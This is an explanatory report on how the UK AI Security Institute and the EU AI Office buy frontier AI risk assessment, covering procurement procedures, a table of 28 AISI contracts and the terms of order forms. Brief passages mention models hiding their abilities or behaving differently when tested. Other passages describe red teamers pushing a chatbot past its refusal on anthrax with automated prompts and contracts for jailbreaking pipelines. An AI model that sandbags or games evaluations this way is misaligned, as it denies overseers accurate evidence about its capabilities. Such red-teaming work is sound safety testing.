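# Government contracts for frontier AI risk assessment in the UK and the European Union

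## Who buys frontier model assessment, and how public buying works

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of models under test keeps changing. Assessing them means finding out how much harm they could do and how well their safeguards hold. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this testing themselves, and governments want to check the results. In Europe, two public bodies pay outsiders to help: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

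Frontier model assessment is a small part of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers. AI assurance also includes work unrelated to frontier models, such as auditing a bank's loan-scoring software to see whether it treats applicants fairly. Market figures for AI assurance as a whole are therefore a poor guide to spending on frontier model assessment.

### What the buyers pay for

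An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation that involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Much of the work in such a test probably comes before any model is tested, because someone has to build the network, plant the weaknesses and confirm that a human expert can get through.

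In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The same newspaper watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It passes such findings to the companies so that they can fix the problem. Red teaming mostly measures the strength of a model's safeguards, whereas the network attack measures the model's abilities. A model with strong safeguards may still have dangerous abilities that a thief or a more patient attacker could use.

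An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person, which neither test shows. Suppose a university asks 60 volunteers with no hacking experience to break into a practice network. Half may use a frontier model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. If 12 of the 30 with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it, the success rate is twice as high with the model, at 40% compared with 20%. With groups this small, the gap could still be luck. A firmer answer requires more volunteers, which is one reason uplift studies are expensive.

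Risk modelling means working out the steps by which a model could contribute to harm, with likelihoods and thresholds. To continue with invented numbers, say that 200 amateurs a year try to break into hospital networks. Without AI, 20% get in, 10% of those reach a critical system, and 25% of those cause a serious disruption. The expected number of serious disruptions is

200 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1 a year.

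A model that raises the share who get in to 40% doubles the result to two a year. If the government will accept no more than 1.5 a year, the threshold is a share of 30%. The inputs are hard to estimate, and an error in any of them carries through to the answer. Volunteers in a study may differ from real criminals, and easier tools may attract more than 200 people.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned that evaluations may not find the limits of a model's capabilities or prove that safeguards work. It said AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. A government that pays for an evaluation gets evidence about a model and has to decide for itself how much to rely on that evidence.

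### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the executives. The government first formed a Frontier AI Taskforce, then replaced it with the AI Safety Institute, which it launched in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on security risks, according to *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by the trade association techUK.

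For most of its life AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department in October. AISI's earlier contracts name DSIT as the buyer, which matters to anyone searching the public record.

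The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. That is a large budget for a body of this kind. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), but that is still a small staff for a remit that ranges from chemical weapons to voter manipulation. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Competing with such offers makes hiring difficult, and buying in expertise is one way around that.

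AISI planned from the start to run evaluations both independently and "in partnership with external organisations", according to a paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department noted in the paper that only a small number of private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most evaluations took place inside the AI companies. The UK therefore started buying in a market with few sellers. The department also reserved tests that touch on national security for the state, because they require very sensitive knowledge that a government cannot share with just any contractor.

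AISI is not a regulator and has no power to compel companies, so it depends on their voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised this weakness in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, by contrast, is a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office's tasks include investigating possible breaches and developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating models.

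The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission has only been able to formally investigate providers, order them to correct problems and fine them since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

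A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Many of the rest do other work, such as promoting AI use in European industry. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Outsiders can fill some of the gap, because the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, according to the Commission's *Article 92* summary.

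The two buyers probably need somewhat different things from a supplier. AISI uses tests to inform ministers and to tell companies what to fix, so a rough result before a model's release is often more useful than a perfect one afterwards. The AI Office may have to defend a finding against a company that faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Its suppliers need methods that another laboratory can repeat and that the company's lawyers can't easily discredit.

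### The suppliers

This work spans several professions. Security firms, which routinely break into clients' computers with permission, can build practice networks and attack safeguards. Non-profit evaluators specialise in frontier models, including whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Research consultancies have more experience with risk modelling, surveying experts and managing large studies. Universities have the laboratories, ethics boards and access to volunteers that an uplift study may need.

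The categories overlap. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names Apollo Research and Faculty AI as firms in the group that has grown up around AISI, along with a think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Legal form is also a weak guide to independence, because a non-profit can take money from the AI companies whose models it tests.

### How a public body buys

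Procurement law in the UK and the EU requires competition by default. The buyer advertises the contract, suppliers bid, and the buyer picks a winner using criteria it published beforehand. The exceptions to competition are important in this field because it has so few specialists.

In a direct award, the buyer chooses a supplier without competition. For larger contracts, the law allows this only on specific grounds, such as extreme urgency or when only one supplier has the necessary technology. Contracts below a certain value face lighter rules. Suppose a non-profit has built the only good test of whether models hide their abilities. A direct award could get that test to AISI while the models it was designed for are still current. But nobody would learn whether a rival could have built something better or cheaper, and the supplier can gain experience from the contract that makes it look like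 the only candidate for the next one.

A dynamic purchasing system is a standing list of approved suppliers. Firms can apply at any time and join if they pass basic checks, for example on finances and experience. When the buyer needs something, it invites the suppliers in the relevant category to bid and signs a contract, called a "call-off", with the winner. This is quicker than a full tender and keeps some competition, though perhaps not much, because a list may include hundreds of software firms but hardly any that have tested a frontier model. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 replaced these systems with similar "dynamic markets" from February 2025, but let existing ones continue for a time.

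For a big, varied job, the buyer can hold an open tender and split it into lots, each with its own specification, budget and winner. One lot might cover biological risks and another cyberattacks, so that a small group of biologists can bid without knowing about network security. The AI Office did this when it sought help enforcing the AI Act. The drawback is that drafting, bidding and scoring can take many months, by which time the models the buyer had in mind may be out of date.

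After choosing a supplier, the buyer publishes an award notice with the winner's name, the procedure used and the contract's value. The notice usually also includes a short description of the work and the contract's dates. UK notices appear on the websites Find a Tender and Contracts Finder, and EU notices appear in the online journal Tenders Electronic Daily.

The value published for a contract may be a ceiling, so a large value is weak evidence of large spending. Suppose AISI signs a two-year contract that allows spending of up to £500,000, then orders £180,000 of work and receives two reports and a set of test questions. The notice may well show the £500,000 ceiling. The £180,000 will appear, if anywhere, in the lists of payments above £25,000 that UK departments publish each month, and those lists don't show whether the work was any good. The public may never see the reports, because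 AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, as The New York Times reported.

Governments also fund this field through grants. Under a contract, the government buys a defined service for its own use and can refuse to pay if the supplier fails to deliver. A grant supports a project that the recipient has proposed and will run, usually with a view to publishing the results. Procurement rules do not normally apply to grants, so a search of award notices will miss them. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grants in the description of its resources but gives no total for contracts. Counting only contracts would therefore understate the institute's funding of the field, though grants should not be counted as purchases.

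### What government demand might do

Some people want governments to use their buying power deliberately. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, called for a "market shaping programme" for AI assurance technologies in *Assuring growth* (2024), with £10 million of AISI's budget as seed funding. It listed uncertainty about demand among the reasons the global market was still open to Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could help "anchor demand" for British firms by setting requirements for public purchases, especially in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them. They would rather AISI did not become a research funder. The government has hinted at a measure of its own, and in October it promised details of support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested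 their systems (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

These proposals assume that public demand can influence the market, but it is unclear whether it has already done so. In 2023 DSIT saw only a handful of private evaluators, and three years later Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" around AISI. Government may have created this market, but the timing fits equally well with the market growing because AI companies became richer, their models became more dangerous, and they needed testers of their own.

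Government demand may sustain the market, in which case most suppliers would shrink or turn to other work without it. Government spending could instead be too small to keep a supplier in business but large enough to determine which risks testers study and which methods they adopt. Or governments may be just one more customer for organisations that AI companies and philanthropists would have kept busy anyway. Which is closest to the truth depends on who else pays the suppliers and what the suppliers would have done without government money.

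## UK award notices: what the AI Security Institute has bought, from whom and at what price

Between December 2023 and December 2025, AISI awarded 20 suppliers at least 28 contracts for assessing frontier models or for research that supports this. The contracts total £27.8 million. The table lists them by award date and gives the latest value DSIT published, with the original value in brackets if it later rose. A "call-off" is a purchase through a dynamic purchasing system. In a "restricted" procedure, the buyer shortlists firms and invites only those to bid. A dash means the number of bids is unknown.

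| Awarded | Supplier | Purpose | Value | Procedure | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Gryphon Scientific | Research and analysis | £392,487 (£267,618) | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Faculty | Jailbreaking, spear-phishing, other research | £1,054,475 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and safeguards | £293,151 (£195,434) | Direct | – |
| Jan 2024 | Ginkgo Bioworks | Biological benchmarks | £289,800 | Direct | 1 |
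| Jan 2024 | Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | £255,600 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | Biological evaluations with tools | £235,084 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Prolific | Volunteers for an uplift study | £220,000 | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | £160,750 (£107,167) | Direct | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Signature Science | Chemical benchmarks | £148,897 (£137,900) | Direct | 1 |
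| Jan 2024 | Gray Swan | Cyber evaluation and safeguards | £128,770 | Direct | – |
| Jun 2024 | Gray Swan | Cyber evaluation and safeguards | £440,000 | Call-off | – |
| Jul 2024 | Deloitte | Chemical and biological benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off | 4 |
| Aug 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Biology uplift study in a laboratory | £210,281 | Call-off | 2 |
| Sep 2024 | Pattern Labs | Safeguards research | £459,875 | Call-off | – |
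| Oct 2024 | Faculty | Mapping attacks and safeguards | £298,630 | Call-off | – |
| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | Running an evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | Call-off | – |
| Dec 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Cyber test tasks | £545,000 | Call-off | – |
| Dec 2024 | Hack The Box | Practice network, critical infrastructure | £590,500 | Probably call-off | – |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Strategic business partner | £1,875,000 | Call-off | – |
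| Dec 2024 | Prolific | Volunteers for several studies | £1,400,000 (£1,000,000) | Restricted | – |
| Dec 2024 | Frontier Economics | Research partner | £3,000,000 | Restricted | – |
| Jan 2025 | SpecOpsInc | Practice network, company systems | £999,600 | Call-off | – |
| Jan 2025 | RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | Call-off | – |
| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | Chemical and biological evaluations | £950,000 | Open | 3 |
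| Jul 2025 | Rethink Priorities | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 18 |
| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Volunteers for 40 to 60 studies | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 2 |
| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct | 1 |
| Dec 2025 | RAND Europe | Monitoring risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | – |

If AISI spent all of this evenly over the two years, it paid these suppliers about £14 million a year, roughly a fifth of its current £66 million budget. The true share is probably lower, because several of the contract values are ceilings and some contracts run into 2026 or 2027.

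### The first direct awards

AISI chose its first supplier, the American consultancy Gryphon Scientific, about six weeks after it was set up, according to Contracts Finder (2024). It awarded its first ten contracts within seven weeks, all of them directly, for £3.2 million in total. Seven of the ten suppliers had American addresses.

Faculty, a London AI company, won the largest contract. Find a Tender (2024) lists work on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), a "jailbreaking pipeline" for getting past safeguards, the obfuscation of biological data, and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). The contract was worth £1,054,475 and covered only three months' work, from 11 January to 11 April (Contracts Finder, 2024).

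The other suppliers had narrower tasks. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, was to identify "red line" biological knowledge and develop benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, worked on biological evaluations of models that can use tools (Find a Tender, 2024). The security firm Trail of Bits had the contract for *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (Find a Tender, 2024). The start-up Gray Swan worked on safeguards and cyber capabilities under a contract valued at £128,770 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, which also works for AI companies, supplied "cyber evaluation, safeguarding analysis and advisory work" (Contracts Finder, 2024).

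For eight of the ten contracts, DSIT justified the lack of competition with the same sentence, changing only the supplier's name. It said that only that supplier could provide the services "owing to technical reasons". This is hard to believe in some cases. Find Tender's *Human Uplift Study* gives this reason for hiring Prolific, which recruits people for online research, but two firms bid for the same kind of work in 2025. DSIT also gave this reason for buying biological benchmarks from Ginkgo, in Find Tender's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024), and chemical benchmarks from Signature Science. Less than six months later, four firms bid to develop benchmarks covering both subjects.

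Haste probably explains the direct awards better than any weakness in those bidders, though some of them may have been new to the field and not any good. Most of the contracts lasted two or three months, so a full tender could have taken longer than the work.

By April 2024 DSIT had raised the value of four of the ten contracts. Pattern Labs' went from £195,434 to £293,151, and Turing Innovations', for expert red teaming, went from £107,167 to £160,750, according to Contracts Finder (2024). (Turing Innovations is the trading company of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.) Both increases are exactly 50%, and so is Gryphon's in dollars, the currency DSIT used to calculate it. The procurement regulations of the time capped additional services from the same contractor at 50% of the original contract's value, so AISI may well have bought as much as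 it could without a new procurement.

Signature Science's contract rose by only 8%, to £148,897, in Contracts Finder (2024), but this took it over the threshold for publication on Find a Tender, the site for larger contracts. DSIT therefore published a second notice there, Find Tender's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024), and did the same for Turing Innovations in Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. Adding up both sites without checking for such pairs will count some contracts twice. Gryphon's contract also appears twice, and Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) still lists the value from before the increase.

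### The move to competition

AISI has awarded 18 of the 28 contracts since mid-2024, and only one was a direct award. It went to SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that also works for the EU's AI Office, for a review of AISI's own risk assessment methods. DSIT again cited technical reasons for the direct award (Find Tender, *Justification*, 2025).

| Procedure | Contracts | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
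| Call-off | 14 | £19.2m | 69% |
| Restricted | 2 | £4.4m | 16% |
| Direct award | 11 | £3.2m | 12% |
| Open tender | 1 | £1.0m | 3% |

It is unclear how much competition there was for ten of the 14 call-offs, worth £8.6 million, because Contracts Finder doesn't give the number of bids and its label for a call-off covers "a mini-competition or direct purchase". The other four call-offs attracted 18, four, two and two bids.

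Notices on Find a Tender can make a competitive purchase look like a direct award. DSIT filed its call-offs there as contracts awarded "without prior publication of a call for competition", because the bidding took place inside the purchasing system. Rethink Priorities' £5 million contract, for which AISI had 18 bids to choose from, therefore appears under the same heading as Faculty's direct award.

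Buying through a standing list was usually quick. AISI chose Smarter Society 12 days after bidding closed, but awarding RAND Europe, a research institute, the contract for cyber uplift studies took five months (Contracts Finder, 2025). That was not much faster than the one open tender, which was for chemical and biological evaluations. DSIT advertised it in August 2024 (Find Tender, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024) and signed a contract with Deloitte six months later.

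In January 2025 AISI planned its own purchasing arrangement. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) describes a group of suppliers who would share up to £19.5 million of "Frontier AI Research Services" over three years, in fields ranging from chemistry to criminology and persuasion. In March AISI held an event for specialists in evaluations, human-participant studies and research infrastructure, and told firms that sell ordinary AI software and integration not to apply, according to Find Tender's *AISI Industry Day* (2025).

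DSIT expected to publish the framework tender in May 2025, but AISI seems to have kept using existing supplier lists. For its two biggest contracts that summer, it used RM6200, the government's general list of AI suppliers. A dedicated framework would have given specialists a clearer sign of future demand, although frameworks don't usually guarantee orders.

### The two £5 million contracts

DSIT signed a contract with the British arm of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, on 1 July 2025 for research and evaluations on frontier models' cyber abilities and capacity to act autonomously. Of the 18 bids, 13 came from small and medium-sized enterprises, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

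AISI scored the bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on "social value", meaning wider benefits such as local jobs. These weights favour specialists over cheaper generalists. Under a common scoring method, the cheapest bid gets all 20 points for price and the others get fewer in proportion. A firm bidding £5 million against a rival's £4 million would then lose four points on price, but could make them up with a quality score six points higher out of 100.

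DSIT gave an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a final value of £5 million in the same notice, without explaining the difference. AISI may have expanded the work during the competition. The higher figure could also be a maximum that allows for later orders, although DSIT recorded no formal options to extend the contract.

The 18 bids suggest that supply has grown since 2023, when DSIT saw only a small number of private evaluators. For comparison, AISI received 14 bids in 2024 for conventional security testing of its own applications, according to Find Tender's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024). But many of the 18 bidders may have been generalists drawn by the size of the contract, and the number of bids doesn't show how many could have done the work well.

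The other £5 million contract went to Prolific in August 2025 and drew only two bids. In Find a Tender (2025), DSIT asked for participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies, which presumably examine how models affect the people who use them. An average uplift study would have 200 participants for four hours each. Most impact studies would have about 1,000 participants, for between 10 and 90 minutes. At the upper end, with 40 impact studies of 90 minutes, the total is

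(20 × 200 × 4) + (40 × 1,000 × 1.5) = 76,000 hours.

If AISI spent the full £5 million on this, it would pay about £66 for each hour of a participant's time, including Prolific's costs and fees. That is far more per hour than an ordinary online survey costs. Some of the impact studies may be much bigger, since DSIT allowed for up to 25,000 participants in one study, or the £5 million may be a ceiling that AISI doesn't expect to reach.

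### What the money is for

Sorting the contracts by main purpose involves some judgement. For example, Gray Swan's two contracts cover both cyber capabilities and safeguards, and count here as cyber. Faculty's first contract had mixed purposes and counts as safeguards.

| Main purpose | Contracts | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomous capabilities | 7 | £8.0m | 29% |
| General research partners and evaluation fund | 4 | £7.6m | 27% |
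| Studies with human participants | 5 | £7.5m | 27% |
| Safeguards and red teaming | 5 | £2.2m | 8% |
| Chemical and biological evaluations | 5 | £2.0m | 7% |
| Risk assessment and monitoring | 2 | £0.4m | 1% |

AISI has bought more cyber work than anything else, though its remit is much wider. This work includes the large Rethink Priorities contract and a smaller one with the same organisation for "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text (Contracts Finder, 2025). Gray Swan's second contract also involved such tasks (Contracts Finder, 2024), and AISI wanted them kept private, presumably so that models could not learn the answers in training.

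AISI also bought two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, and specified them in almost the same words. One was to resemble critical national infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2025). Stotles, a company that collects procurement data, lists its supplier as Hack The Box and its price as £590,500. AISI bought the other, which was to resemble a company's network, from SpecOpsInc of Seattle for £999,600 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The second range may have cost 69% more because it had a larger network or more scenarios, or because buyers and sellers had not yet settled on a normal price for such work.

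Chemical and biological evaluations take a much smaller share. After the direct awards to Ginkgo, FutureHouse and Signature Science, Deloitte won a £400,000 call-off for benchmarks in July 2024, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Deloitte then won the £950,000 open tender. Its work under that contract includes writing questions and scoring guides and supplying experts whose answers AISI can compare with a model's. According to Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte would probably subcontract 9% of the contract, about £85,500, for laboratory studies. DSIT did not name the subcontractor. The subcontractor's identity matters because the field has few specialists, so two apparent competitors could be relying on the same laboratory.

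Imperial College ran a biology study that belongs with the human participants in the table. It was to be a randomised trial in which people with different levels of expertise attempted a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading AI model or a human expert. Including the human expert allows the researchers to compare the model with help a determined person might otherwise seek. Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) lists the cost of the whole trial as £210,281, slightly less than the £220,000 AISI had agreed to pay Prolific for recruitment alone that January.

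AISI may have spent less on outside chemical and biological work because it planned from the start to leave the most sensitive tests to the state. If so, the table understates how much attention the government gives these risks.

The safeguards contracts are mostly small. Pattern Labs was to provide a research team to develop new attacks and defences for up to nine months, for £459,875 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Faculty was to map the safeguards of selected commercial models and ways to bypass them, for £298,630 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

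Three larger contracts are so broad that their titles reveal little about the work. Frontier Economics, a London consultancy, can receive up to £3 million for research that AISI orders project by project until January 2027, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Capgemini, an IT services company, became a "strategic business partner" for £1.9 million. DSIT wrote in the description of that contract that AISI was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (Contracts Finder, 2025). This is the clearest statement in any of the notices that AISI wanted its purchases to build up the market, but it doesn't show whether they did.

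The evaluation fund may have been better suited to that aim. AISI wanted to use the £2.3 million fund to "massively increase" its number of evaluations, and Smarter Society, a small London firm, was to administer it (Contracts Finder (2025)). Most of the money was presumably meant for other organisations. Twenty small teams with £100,000 each might change the market more than one established consultancy with £2 million, but DSIT named only the administrator, not the recipients.

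Risk assessment comes last, with SaferAI's review and a RAND Europe study of how to identify and monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure (Contracts Finder (2026)). AISI buys far more evidence about models than advice on how much risk to accept, though it may do most of its risk modelling itself.

### Concentration and repeat business

Prolific holds contracts worth £6.6 million and Rethink Priorities £5.5 million, together 44% of the total. The five largest suppliers hold 70%. These shares depend heavily on how complete the list is. Rethink Priorities' largest contract, worth £5 million, is 18% of the value of all 28 contracts. It would be 59% if a search had found only seven, worth about £8.5 million in total: that contract, the evaluation fund, Faculty's second contract, RAND Europe's infrastructure study, SaferAI's review, and the early awards to Pattern Labs and Turing Innovations.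 The shares would change again if the list of 28 is missing a few contracts of similar size.

Seven of the 20 suppliers won more than one contract, and together they hold 62% of the value. A second contract suggests that AISI was satisfied with the first, and the public notices contain almost no other evidence of quality. It could also mean that the supplier had become hard to replace.

Prolific is the best example of this. It won its first contract, worth £220,000, with no competitor in January 2024. It then won a £1 million contract through a restricted procedure, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Four months after that contract began, DSIT raised its value to £1.4 million, explaining in Find Tender's *prj_4673* (2025) that "technical studies could not be migrated to a different supplier mid-study". The £5 million contract followed in August. Being the incumbent probably helped Prolific,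 but it already had a large pool of participants before AISI existed, which may have mattered more.

The early direct awards helped the other suppliers less. Faculty, Pattern Labs and Gray Swan each won one later contract, for a combined £1.2 million. The remaining six do not appear in the table again. Newcomers, including Rethink Priorities, whose first contract was a call-off, won most of the later business.

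Suppliers with US addresses hold £10.6 million of AISI's contracts, or 38% by value. This includes £6.4 million for Prolific's American company, although AISI's first contract with Prolific was with its London company. If all of Prolific's contracts count as British, the American share falls to 15%.

### Ceilings, errors and late notices

DSIT published a range as well as a value for three of the contracts. The evaluation fund's range went up to £5.3 million, Capgemini's to £4.5 million and Faculty's second contract's to £900,000. An earlier Contracts Finder (2024) entry, which DSIT replaced the same day, had put the top of Faculty's range at £600,000. Using the top of each range would raise the total for all 28 contracts from £27.8 million to £34 million. AISI's payments could be well below any of these figures.

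Some of the notices are also hard to find. DSIT entered the value in place of the title for three contracts, including Prolific's largest, which is called "5000000". SaferAI's contract is called "Justification", and Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag contract is filed under surveillance systems. DSIT listed the buyer for Faculty's first contract as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished almost a year earlier. Other entries are implausible. DSIT recorded price as the award criterion for contracts with only one bidder, and it dated Gray Swan's second award two months after the work began (the table uses the starting date).

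Late publication is a bigger problem for anyone trying to follow the market. DSIT awarded the evaluation fund contract in October 2024 and published it in October 2025, six months after it ended. SpecOpsInc's cyber range contract appeared on Contracts Finder eight weeks after its end date. Rethink Priorities' first contract appeared there in October 2025, ten months after its award. When DSIT announced the £5 million contract in July 2025, rivals could not have learned from Contracts Finder that the winner was already building cyber tests for AISI.

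The total also leaves out other spending connected with AISI. DSIT agreed to pay Mila, a Canadian research institute, £720,000 to help deliver the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, according to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025). AISI's Challenge Fund advertised research grants of £50,000 to £200,000 in Contracts Finder (2025). The 28 contracts may not include all of DSIT's evaluation work. Under *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, which is not counted as a separate contract in the total, a supplier was to plan and design tests for capabilities that could lead to catastrophic misuse.

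The newest contract in the table dates from December 2025. AISI has since bought more support services, including security and programme support from Avella Security in June 2026 (Find a Tender, *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services*, 2026). DSIT also signed a £10.5 million contract in January 2026 for a Centre for AI Measurement, run by the National Physical Laboratory (Find a Tender). The contract covers four years from April and is separate from AISI's budget for evaluations.

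A lull in evaluation contracts could mean that AISI is still placing orders under its two £5 million contracts or doing more of the work itself. But DSIT took almost a year to publish the evaluation fund contract, so some 2026 awards may not be public yet.

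## UK contract texts: what suppliers must deliver and what stays secret

The terms of a purchase are in the order form, not in the award notice. DSIT has published order forms for at least five purchases from AISI's suppliers, all using the template for RM6200, the government's list of AI suppliers. Only the form for RAND Europe, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), comes with its specification, which describes the work. The other four forms have the same title.

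### RAND Europe's study of critical infrastructure

DSIT hired RAND Europe to study how critical infrastructure sectors use AI, how that use could lead to harm, and how the government could monitor the risk. The contract ran from 5 January to 5 July 2026. It gives the best view of how AISI manages a supplier, though it involved no model testing.

RAND had to record which AI tools each sector used, for what tasks and how widely. It also had to analyse "pathways to risk" and develop monitoring methods together with the people who would use them, such as regulators. DSIT set five deadlines:

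| Due in 2026 | Deliverable |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Final project schedule, with a register of risks |
| 9 February | Map of AI adoption and risks across all sectors, with priorities |
| 30 March | Draft monitoring frameworks for energy and water |
| 25 May | Draft framework for all sectors, with indicators and ways to collect data |
| 29 June | Final framework, "tested and validated", with guidance and a plan for a pilot |

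The map was due only five weeks after the contract began, so RAND probably had to rely mostly on existing data and a few interviews.

There is no formal acceptance test. AISI's project manager, its research lead and the senior official responsible for the funding sign off the final work. DSIT didn't define "tested and validated". It didn't say, for example, how many regulators had to try the framework or what would count as failure. RAND had to arrange an independent quality check, perhaps by an outside academic, and give DSIT all the underlying data so that officials could run their own checks. Access to the data is probably more useful than the independent check, because RAND would choose the reviewer.

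DSIT doesn't pay extra if a draft needs many rounds of comments. RM6200's standard terms, printed in the Crown Prosecution Service's order form (2024) for an AI consultancy contract, contain stronger remedies. The buyer can withhold payment for missing or partial work, demand a plan to put things right, and end the contract at once for a serious breach. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 90 days' notice. These remedies work well against a supplier that delivers late or not at all, but less well against one that delivers a report on time but reaches a wrong conclusion.

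The specification contradicts itself in places. The milestone dates are "indicative", yet delivery on time is "of the essence". One passage bases payment on time and materials, and another on a fixed price. A drafter's note, "Reference service levels here", is still in the text. DSIT seems to have assembled the document from older ones, so it is weak evidence of what AISI insisted on in practice.

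DSIT told bidders that it would pay at most £350,000 and did not have to spend any of it. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists the contract at £348,959, 0.3% below the maximum. RAND probably priced its bid to fit the budget, in which case the bidders competed mainly on quality. Neither figure shows what DSIT eventually paid.

### How the other contracts compare

The other order forms are with Rethink Priorities for cyber tests (DSIT, 2024), Faculty for a survey of safeguards (DSIT, 2024), Faculty again (DSIT, 2024) and Trail of Bits (DSIT, undated).

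| Supplier | Subject | Start and end dates | Yearly charges | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe | AI risks to infrastructure | Shown | Hidden | Published |
| Rethink Priorities | Private cyber tests | Shown | Shown | Not attached |
| Faculty, October 2024 | Survey of safeguards | Shown | Shown | Not attached |
| Faculty, December 2024 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Not attached |
| Trail of Bits | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Not attached |

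Rethink Priorities accepted a stricter rule on deadlines than RAND did, under which missing two agreed deliverables in one month counts as a "critical" failure. DSIT can also make deductions for poor service, but the form has only the placeholder "[Insert £value]" where the maximum deduction should be.

Rethink's contract was also less secure. Delays in contracting had pushed part of the work into the next financial year, for which DSIT had no confirmed budget. DSIT therefore added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025, four months after it began, with a month's notice. Such terms are risky for a small organisation that hires specialists for a project. The work seems to have gone on longer than planned, since Contracts Finder gives an end date of 30 September, almost four months after the one in the order form.

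AISI was to use Faculty's survey in its "threat models", which are assessments of how attackers might get around a model's defences, according to Stotles' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*. Faculty had two subcontractors in important roles, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, and Rethink had one, Crystal Peak. The award notices for these contracts name only the main supplier, so order forms are a better source for finding out who does the work.

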